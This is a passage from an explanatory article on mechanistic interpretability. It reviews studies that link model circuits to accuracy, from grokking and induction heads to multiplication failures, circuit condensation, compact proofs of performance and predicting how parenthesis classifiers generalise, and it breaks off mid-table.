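Suppose on a training pair the circuit adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and the memorising weights add 5. Removing the circuit's contribution leaves the answer right, so the excluded loss is low. On an unseen pair, the circuit still adds 3 to the right answer, but the memorising weights might add 5 to a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong even though the circuit alone would have got it right.

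Nanda and colleagues found three phases in their main run:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network comes to rely on the Fourier method for its training answers, but its test accuracy barely rises. Test accuracy jumps in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorising weights, which are no longer needed to fit the training data. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. Test accuracy therefore depends on how strong the circuit is relative to everything else that affects the logits, and a measure of the circuit alone can improve for thousands of epochs before accuracy does.

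The same phases appeared in four more networks with different seeds. All five finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In each of the four new networks, removing the key frequencies after training raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss. These results are good causal evidence from several models that the finished networks depend on the circuit. The evidence that the circuit's growth produces the later jump is less direct, since it comes from the order of events.

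These measures also have a practical limitation. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial workaround, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest. This still requires knowing that the network will use the Fourier method, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

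Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a measure that requires knowing only the task. Their Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in a network's hidden activations that depends only on the sum of the two inputs. They trained 20 single-hidden-layer networks (not transformers) using a modulus of 31, and decided before the runs which stretch of training to examine. Over that stretch, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90% and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

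They also fitted a new output layer to each network's hidden activations at many points in training, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden activations were therefore already good enough for high accuracy, and the network's own output layer limited it. One-layer transformers with moduli of 89 and 113 also became accurate on held-out pairs while their training loss was rising.

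The Fourier fraction is useful for tracking one network over time, but a single value is hard to interpret on its own. A network with a fraction of 0.12 had over 90% accuracy, and even an ideal network of a closely related type would score only 0.4.

### Induction strength

For induction, the usual measure is the strength of individual heads. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* defines a head's induction strength as

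$$A_{q,\text{right}} - \operatorname{mean}(A_{q,\text{wrong}}),$$

where $A_{q,\text{right}}$ is the attention from the query to the token with the right answer, and the second term is the average attention to the tokens with wrong ones. A head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the right token and an average of 0.05 on each wrong one has a strength of 0.65.

The study's two-layer network read a list of neighbouring pairs from a ranking, each labelled with its order, and then had to give the order of one of those pairs. After about 12,000 training steps, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose. At the same time, the induction strength of every second-layer head rose sharply. This correlation alone does not show that stronger induction raised accuracy, because something else that changed at that point could have done so.

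The researchers therefore ablated the second-layer heads one at a time. Most of the heads, including those with high induction strength, had little effect on accuracy when removed. Removing head 4 badly damaged accuracy, even though its induction strength was low. When the researchers kept only head 4 and one other head, accuracy closely followed the other head's induction strength.

The two experiments are consistent if the strong heads can replace one another but none of them can replace head 4. Head 4 was the only indispensable head, yet it would rank near the bottom by induction strength. The researchers suggest that it routes essential information while the other heads do the matching, though they did not identify that information. These ablations are causal evidence that induction strength matters, but they compare heads within one network and don't show that networks with stronger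 heads are more accurate.

The relation also holds only for some inputs. This network had strong induction heads but could not make transitive inferences. When the researchers first trained the same architecture on linear regression problems, it could make those inferences even though it had no induction heads.

### A model that can multiply and one that can't

A comparison between a model that succeeds and one that fails can show whether the failing model lacks part of the circuit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, made such a comparison for products of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits of the two factors from the right as $a_0, \dots, a_3$ and $b_0, \dots, b_3$. Long multiplication then gives each digit $c_k$ of the product as

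$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

where $r_k$ is the carry and $r_{-1} = 0$. For 12 × 34, the running sums are $\hat c_0 = 2 \times 4 = 8$, then $\hat c_1 = 1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, and then $\hat c_2 = 1 \times 3 + 1 = 4$, which gives 408. The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest because they combine many partial products with a carry that depends on all the earlier ones.

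Bai and colleagues trained two models to multiply, each with two layers of four heads. One trained only on questions and answers. The other also saw the written working at first, and the researchers removed eight tokens of it at each epoch until only the question and answer remained. The second model reached 100% accuracy. The first got under 1% of products right, although it got about 81% of the eight individual digits right on average. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, then the third-lowest, $c_2$, but never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer did no better than the first.

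In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to pairs of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at earlier positions. The second layer then retrieves this information. To produce $c_2$, for example, it reads from the position of $b_2$, where the first layer has gathered the digits for $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and from other positions that supply the remaining products. A linear probe also recovered the running sum $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from this model than from the failed one.

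Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on the logits of each answer digit. In the failed model, some of the digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not. Any model that always gets a digit of the product right must respond to every question digit that can change it. The missing effects therefore describe the failure in more detail, but this intervention on the input doesn't show what inside the model produced it.

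Their repair experiment is more informative. They trained another two-layer model without any written working but attached a linear readout to two of its second-layer heads, and penalised the model when the readout did not equal the running sum:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}\big[(\text{readout}_k - \hat c_k)^2\big].$$

The repaired model reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar pattern of storing and collecting digit pairs. Its circuit didn't exactly match that of the first successful model, because it also had a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The experiment shows that training a small transformer to represent the running sum can make it succeed. It doesn't isolate the effect of the circuit's connections, because the penalty also supplies the intermediate results. The conclusion rests on one detailed comparison of two models and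 the repaired one.

Other studies suggest that the failure depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), reversing the answer's digits left accuracy at 0%, and adding layers raised it to only 8.7%. When the researchers also increased the proportion of easy examples, accuracy reached 99.9%. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that a 12-layer transformer learned to write out products of two 15-digit numbers directly, given suitable data. The 12-layer failure that Bai and colleagues found is therefore not a limit of the architecture and can be avoided in more than one way.

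### Stability across kinds of input

A model might also fail because it uses different circuits for inputs that call for the same method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. For a subtask $s$, the importance of a connection $e$ is the average increase in loss when one ablates it:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big].$$

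Sun ranks all the connections by importance for each subtask, computes the rank correlation between each pair of subtasks, and defines stability as the average correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. This method doesn't need an arbitrary cutoff to decide which connections are in the circuit.

Sun's four models are larger language models, with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The first test, like the earlier study by Sun, Sun and Shepard, divided Gemma-2-2b's addition problems into 64 classes by the lengths of the two numbers. With a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the problems fell into roughly five groups, and problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from those with a longer second number. Accuracy also depended on which number was longer. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points, even though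 the order of the numbers does not affect the sum.

Sun describes this as a potential causal link between unstable circuits and failures to generalise. But the experiment changed only the problems, not the model's stability. For instance, problems with a longer first number may have been more common in the training text, which could explain both their different circuit and their higher accuracy.

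The second test shows that more stability isn't always better. Sun gave phi-1.5 logical expressions to evaluate. In expressions containing only "not", parentheses never change the answer, but adding them changed the model's circuit and lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat expressions with and without them differently. The circuit changed here too, but accuracy held steady. We therefore can't tell whether an unstable circuit is a fault without knowing which inputs should be solved the same way.

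In the last test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering raised both accuracy and stability. But Sun had divided the questions into five groups at random, so the groups did not call for different skills. As Sun points out, stability here is closer to a measure of how much the estimated circuit varies from sample to sample. Because the change of prompt affected both accuracy and stability, the test does not show that either one affected the other.

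### Repairing an underused circuit

Researchers can test whether a better circuit produces higher accuracy by improving the circuit in a trained model and measuring the change in accuracy. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first confirmed that the model contains the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a smaller model. They then gave it a task about coloured objects. After one solved example, a question might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil.

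In the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Path patching showed that 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as in the name task. In the name task, the inhibition heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the repeated name. They were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal. Another head, which lowers the score of whatever token it attends to, was mostly inactive.

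Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads, three inhibition heads and the score-lowering one, to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Score-lowering head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes. On questions the model had already answered correctly, the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

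The experiment is clearly causal, but the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make the repair. The result for the score-lowering head is therefore not very surprising, since pointing it at the two wrong answers nearly gives the model the right one. The inhibition heads are better evidence because they work mainly by changing what later heads attend to. The experiment shows that the later part of the circuit works when it receives the right signal, and that a poor signal accounts for most of the errors. It doesn't give the model a way to produce that signal itself, and it covers only one model and one task.

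### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) can improve a circuit without anyone supplying the answers at test time. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B, a much larger language model, with three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read what each of seven boxes contained, then had to say what was in one of them. Fine-tuning on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to this task, raised accuracy from 66% to 82%.

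Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. It works out the position of the right object in the text, passes this position on, and finally fetches the object from there. They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
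| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size reached at most 1% accuracy. In the two models trained on arithmetic, the original heads alone account for six or seven points of the 16-point gain, so these heads got better at the task. The rest of the gain depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit from scratch in these two models, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

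To find where the improvement comes from, they used activation patching, running both models on the same input and inserting the outputs of certain fine-tuned heads into the original model. Inserting the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the original model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Doing the same with the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy considerably.

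This is the most direct evidence here that a difference between circuits accounts for a difference in accuracy, because the researchers transferred the difference from one model to another. It shows less precisely which step improved. The outputs of the heads that fetch the object already reflect all the earlier steps, so inserting them would raise accuracy even if fine-tuning had improved only those steps. The gain from the heads that pass on the position suggests that at least part of the improvement comes before the object is fetched. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that one task and three fine-tuned models can't show how common this is.

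### Changing the size of a circuit

The more accurate Llama models had the larger circuits, which goes against the idea that a smaller circuit is a better one. It is also possible to change a circuit's size drastically while accuracy stays almost the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, did so with further training. Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the answer.
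2. Cut the weakest, up to 30% of them, by feeding them activations from a corrupted input.
3. Train a small set of added weights until the model, using only the remaining connections, reproduces the original model's output.
4. Keep the result only if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

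Senthil Kumar applied this to four tasks in eight language models, with three seeds for each combination. Only one of the models, GPT-2 small, counts as small. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best search of the unmodified model in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. Running the same search without updating any weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

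The small circuits really do carry the behaviour. The table gives the median accuracy of the models before and after removing the circuit, and after removing an equal number of random connections instead:

| Task | Average reduction in size | Intact | Circuit removed | Random connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 17.7× | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Induction | 18.2× | 100% | 0% | 96% |
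| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1× | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Program documentation | 2.7× | 100% | 0% | 97% |

For indirect object identification, 52% is close to chance because there are only two possible answers.

Accuracy stayed the same partly because the method rejects any cut that lowers it too much. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether circuit size and accuracy are related in uncondensed models. It does prove that a circuit can become many times smaller without any gain or serious loss in accuracy, so size alone can't explain why one model is more accurate than another. However, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by a median of 9% on encyclopedia articles that the method had not used.

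Small circuits are easier to test thoroughly. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of the connections in 19 of the smallest and found that 11 of these circuits needed every connection. In 10 of the 11 combinations that could be checked, the condensed circuits were also better than ordinary circuits with the same number of connections at predicting which inputs the original model would get wrong. A small circuit can therefore describe a model better without making the model any better at the task.

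### Readable models that perform badly

Even without any retraining, a circuit's size can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether one ignores the signs of its components' contributions. Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to the logit of the predicted token, 100 others add 0.2 each, and another 100 subtract 0.2 each. The net total is 10, and the two large components are enough to reach 90% of it. If one ignores the signs, the total is 50, and reaching 90% of it takes 177 components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across 18 models, a single prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when signs were ignored, but on dozens when net contributions were counted.

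Oskin also trained versions of a model with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in the activation function, the nonlinear function inside the MLPs. Sigmoid and softplus, whose output always rises with their input, made it much easier to tell from a neuron's weights which inputs activate it. However, these neurons never output exactly zero, which makes them harder to edit. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, also made neurons easier to interpret but lowered accuracy.

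The clearest warning comes from eight training runs of the unmodified design, which differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. Five trained successfully and three did not. Oskin sorted them by performance before computing how readable they were:

| | Five successful runs | Three failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage | 24.8–27.4% | 15.2–21.4% |
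| Readability score of the neurons | 33.6–38.4 | 40.7–49.2 |
| Variety of representations in the early layers | 98–107 | 30–46 |

Every failed run was more readable than every successful one, and the most readable model was the least accurate. Across all eight runs, the rank correlation between readability and accuracy is −0.88, mostly because of the gap between the two groups. This may be because the failed models had far less variety in their early layers (last row), so there was less to read. Eight runs of one design can't establish how general this pattern is, and no one varied readability while holding the rest of the model fixed.

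## Deriving an accuracy figure from the circuit

If a circuit fully explained a model's accuracy, we could calculate the accuracy from the circuit without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this by using a circuit to prove that a model must answer at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The paper judges the explanation by how close this guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof takes. Both measures are needed, because running the model on every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, and a guarantee of 0% takes no computation to prove.

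### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task is to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. They trained each model on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, yet average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

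In this circuit, the head attends mostly to the largest number and then copies what it attends to. Before the softmax, a number's attention score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in value, almost regardless of the other inputs. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each step multiplies the attention by $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy was 0.9993 with the position-dependent part of the scores set to zero.

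Attending fully to a number raises its logit about 21.7 above the average of the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

The hardest inputs for this circuit are ones like 40, 39, 39, 39, where the three other numbers are all one lower than the maximum. If each 39 gets one unit of attention, the 40 gets 3.44 units, so its share is

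$$\frac{3.44}{3.44 + 1 + 1 + 1} = \frac{3.44}{6.44} \approx 0.53.$$

The other 0.47 of the attention goes to 39. If copying added exactly 21.7 to the logit of the attended number and nothing to the rest, 40 would get about 11.6 and 39 about 10.1, so the right answer would win by 1.5. A share just over one half is therefore enough even when all the remaining attention goes to the same wrong answer. Other inputs are easier. If the three smaller numbers are each two lower than the maximum, the maximum gets 80% of the attention. If the smaller numbers differ, the remaining attention is split among different wrong answers.

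### Replacing the unexplained parts by their worst case

The trained models follow this description only approximately, so the calculation is not yet a proof. The attention scores don't rise by exactly the same amount at each step, copying is stronger for some numbers than for others, and the last number also affects the logits without going through the head.

Gross and colleagues replace these leftovers with whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, rather than with zero or an average as in an ordinary ablation. They call this a pessimal ablation. If the right answer still has the highest logit, the model must get that input right, because the real leftovers can't be worse. Otherwise, the proof counts the input as wrong, even though the model may well answer it correctly.

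To save computation, a proof must also cover many inputs at once. The "cubic" proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. For the input [10, 50, 20, 30], the relevant simpler versions include [10, 50, 10, 30] and [20, 50, 20, 30]. The attention head's output is a weighted average, and a mixture of two distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this for their architecture, so if the model gets all the simpler versions right, it must also get the original right. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, compared with the fifth power for brute force.

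The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the fact that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. A number far enough below the maximum gets so little attention that the proof can assume the worst case for what the head copies from it. If a number is too close to the maximum for this to work, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong.

| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations |
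|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with the crudest bound on the last number's direct effect | 0.000003 | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof in the table guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

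The savings in computation are larger for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take an infeasible number of operations, about $2^{148}$. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 99.5% estimated from samples.

### What the gap measures

Brute force gives the models' exact accuracy, 0.9992, while the sub-cubic proof gives a lower bound of 0.702. The difference is the share of inputs that the models answer correctly but for which the proof can't rule out a mistake.

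Inputs with a number just below the maximum are more common than one might expect. A proof that failed on every input where some smaller number is within five of the maximum, and succeeded on all the others, would guarantee an accuracy of only about $(59/64)^4$, or 72%. This is a count of inputs, not a breakdown of the actual proof, but it shows how a model with almost no errors can have a bound near 0.70. The model's margin is smallest on these inputs, so pessimistic estimates eliminate it most easily there.

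Some of the gap can come from assuming worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the same number $y$. When $y=1$, the first part contributes 0 and the second contributes $10 \pm 1$. When $y=2$, the first contributes 10 and the second contributes $0 \pm 1$. The true minimum of the sum is 9. But if we minimise each part separately, we get $0 + (-1) = -1$, which uses $y=1$ for the first part and $y=2$ for the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part before minimising, which here gives $10 - 1 = 9$. In the sub-cubic proof, this raised the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

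Small errors are harder to deal with when they have no known pattern. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms each move a logit up or down by 0.01. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.3, which is too small to cancel the margin of 1.5 in the example above. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10.

Multiplying matrices makes this worse, because errors in one matrix also multiply errors in the next. The matrix of attention scores is very close to one that depends only on the size of the attended number, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. But this matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the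 matrices out would prevent this, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that kind of computation.

Comparing models under the same kind of proof gives some evidence that the bounds track the quality of the explanation. Models whose attention matrices were closer to the simple form tended to have higher bounds, and in the clearest case this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between models. Across different kinds of proof, however, those that use more of the explanation tend to give lower bounds, because they use it to compress the model further, and compression loses detail. A bound is therefore a fair measure of understanding only when we compare proofs that take similar amounts of computation.

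### Networks that compose permutations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of test to compare two explanations of networks that combine permutations: Chughtai and colleagues' linear operators and Stander and colleagues' cosets. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two of them, $x$ and $y$, the network must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer (not transformers) and found a structure that neither explanation had described.

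In their account, the network uses a set $B$ of vectors that every permutation merely shuffles. For five objects, this can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Let $\rho(g)$ be the matrix that shuffles them according to the permutation $g$, and let $a$ be a fixed vector. The score for a candidate answer $z$ is then a sum of terms of the form

$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^{\top}(b - b')\big).$$

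The permutation $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is the right answer. In that case, each pair of vectors contributes a penalty proportional to $b^{\top}b'$. This penalty would be largest for pairs with $b = b'$, but the ReLU factor is zero for those pairs, so the right answer does not incur the largest penalties.

The formula also makes the proof short. In an idealised network that follows it exactly, the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for all 14,400 questions, so one run is enough to find it. The verifier then calculates how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealised ones for each question, and counts the questions for which the margin is larger than this distance.

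The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. All the networks had essentially perfect accuracy, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. The average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%. A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues then inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not match their account. In some, the vector $a$ varied between pairs when it should have been constant, and others lacked some of the pairs. The remaining 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which is enough to produce the 50.4% average across all 100, so the other 45 contributed essentially nothing. The bounds therefore distinguished between equally accurate networks that computed their answers differently.

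Interventions had been less able to distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues repeated the causal tests that earlier researchers had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network where that explanation could not be right. The results were in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the explanation.

### Pessimism or poor understanding

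Gross and colleagues regard the difficulties with their proofs as difficulties in understanding the network. Wu and colleagues are more cautious. They count a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but don't count a loose or trivial bound as strong evidence against it.

The more cautious view fits the results better. All 100 permutation networks have the property that the coset explanation describes, yet the explanation yields an accuracy bound of 0%, because it leaves many of the weights undetermined and the proof has to assume the worst case for them. The 0% shows that the proof could not derive an accuracy figure from this explanation, but a false explanation would give the same result. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

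The sub-cubic bound doubled from 0.349 to 0.702 with the same circuit and almost the same amount of computation, which also shows how much the bound can depend on the method. Even so, the method is hard to separate from an understanding of the model, because the trick works well when some parts of the model barely vary with certain inputs, and the researchers knew which parts from studying the circuit.

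An ordinary ablation can help tell the two problems apart. If removing the unexplained parts leaves accuracy unchanged but the proof still gives a loose bound, the worst-case assumption is probably the cause. If accuracy drops, the explanation omits something the model uses. This check requires isolating the unexplained parts, which was possible for the effect of position on attention.

There may also be nothing more to understand. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, even someone who understands every pattern in the network may be unable to write a compact proof. The alternative is to give up the guarantee and estimate accuracy by assuming that the unexplained parts behave like random noise unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

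### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the largest-of-four study, has pursued this alternative. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC seeks to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding because 10,000 random inputs would be enough to estimate a typical largest-of-four model's accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, while the cubic proof falls almost five points short of the true accuracy.

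ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but it uses the term for estimates that never assume unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. Suppose a simple argument from a network's structure predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs. An estimate based on sampling would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would barely move from 0, because 100 inputs are a tiny fraction of the total, and it could change substantially only if someone found the structure that makes the output 1.

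ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this standard to very small trained networks. It examines three in detail. These are recurrent networks, not transformers, and they find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two logits always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that depend on the region of the plane in which the inputs lie. If the coefficients were equal, the sign would always be right. In the two regions where mistakes can happen, they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$. The inputs that the network gets wrong therefore form a thin wedge with a share of about

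$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured error rate. Getting this figure by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

Checking regions one by one works for such a small network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. To prevent a long list of cases from passing as an explanation, ARC also counts how many bits of unexpected information must be checked. The total is about 40 bits, plausibly no more than training needed to select the weights, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

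The next network has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

Researchers have not managed to derive an accuracy figure from the circuit of a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one approximately tracks the largest of the numbers so far, leaving out the latest, and others track the maximum with a different number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, though it needs 22 neurons. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, and their approximations introduced errors they couldn't account for.

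The method has worked better for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and some higher-order patterns, without running any inputs through the network. For random MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

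The advantage is even greater for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as running $N$ samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30%. Sampling would usually miss such outputs.

The method works because activations in a wide random network are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order corrections are enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order patterns much more important, and that an estimate that leaves them out could be badly wrong. The researchers hope to track these patterns as they appear during training and add them to the calculation, but they do not yet have a general way to do this. One of them wrote in 2026 that they did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

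## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

The proofs for the largest-of-four models cover every input those models can receive. Most models also receive inputs unlike any in their training data, and a high test score doesn't guarantee accuracy on those inputs. If we understand a model's circuit, we should be able to predict which of them it will get wrong.

### One training set, several rules

The parenthesis classifiers that Li and colleagues trained are well suited to testing this. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. A model can reach that accuracy with either the full rule, Nested, or the shortcut, Equal-Count. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Equal-Count accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$, and Nested also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$.

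The models had one to three layers and 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues tested them on 1,000 new strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested. They counted "invalid" as the right answer, so a model that follows Nested scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%.

Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had one layer. Twenty-eight models scored at least 90%, but only three scored 100%, so most of the "Nested" models follow the rule only approximately. Another 18 scored about 55%. They accepted any string that began with an opening mark, and about 55% of the new strings begin with a closing one.

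These 18 models can't be using the first-symbol rule on ordinary strings. It would accept all valid strings and about half of the invalid ones, for accuracy of roughly 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the model learned to override it on ordinary strings but not on new ones. In support of this, all 18 are one-layer models trained without weight decay, and weight decay tends to remove unused parts of a model. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also went through a stage of about 55% accuracy on the new strings.

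Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a model learned. But changing only the initial weights or the order of the data could change the score on new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### Heads that track the nesting rule

To predict a model's rule from its internals, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. Position $j$ is a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or every violation gets less. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

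Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string has more closing marks than opening ones, and otherwise to the other positions. In `())(`, for example, the third symbol is the only violation. A violation-detecting head attends mostly to that symbol, while a sign-matching head attends to the other three because the string has two marks of each kind. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

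The prediction is that a model with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings will follow Nested on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the new strings. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. It is not surprising that the rest lacked one, since Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention.

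Li and colleagues then compared this predictor with two others on models they had not used for fitting. One was a classifier trained on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other used only the model's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind.

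| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
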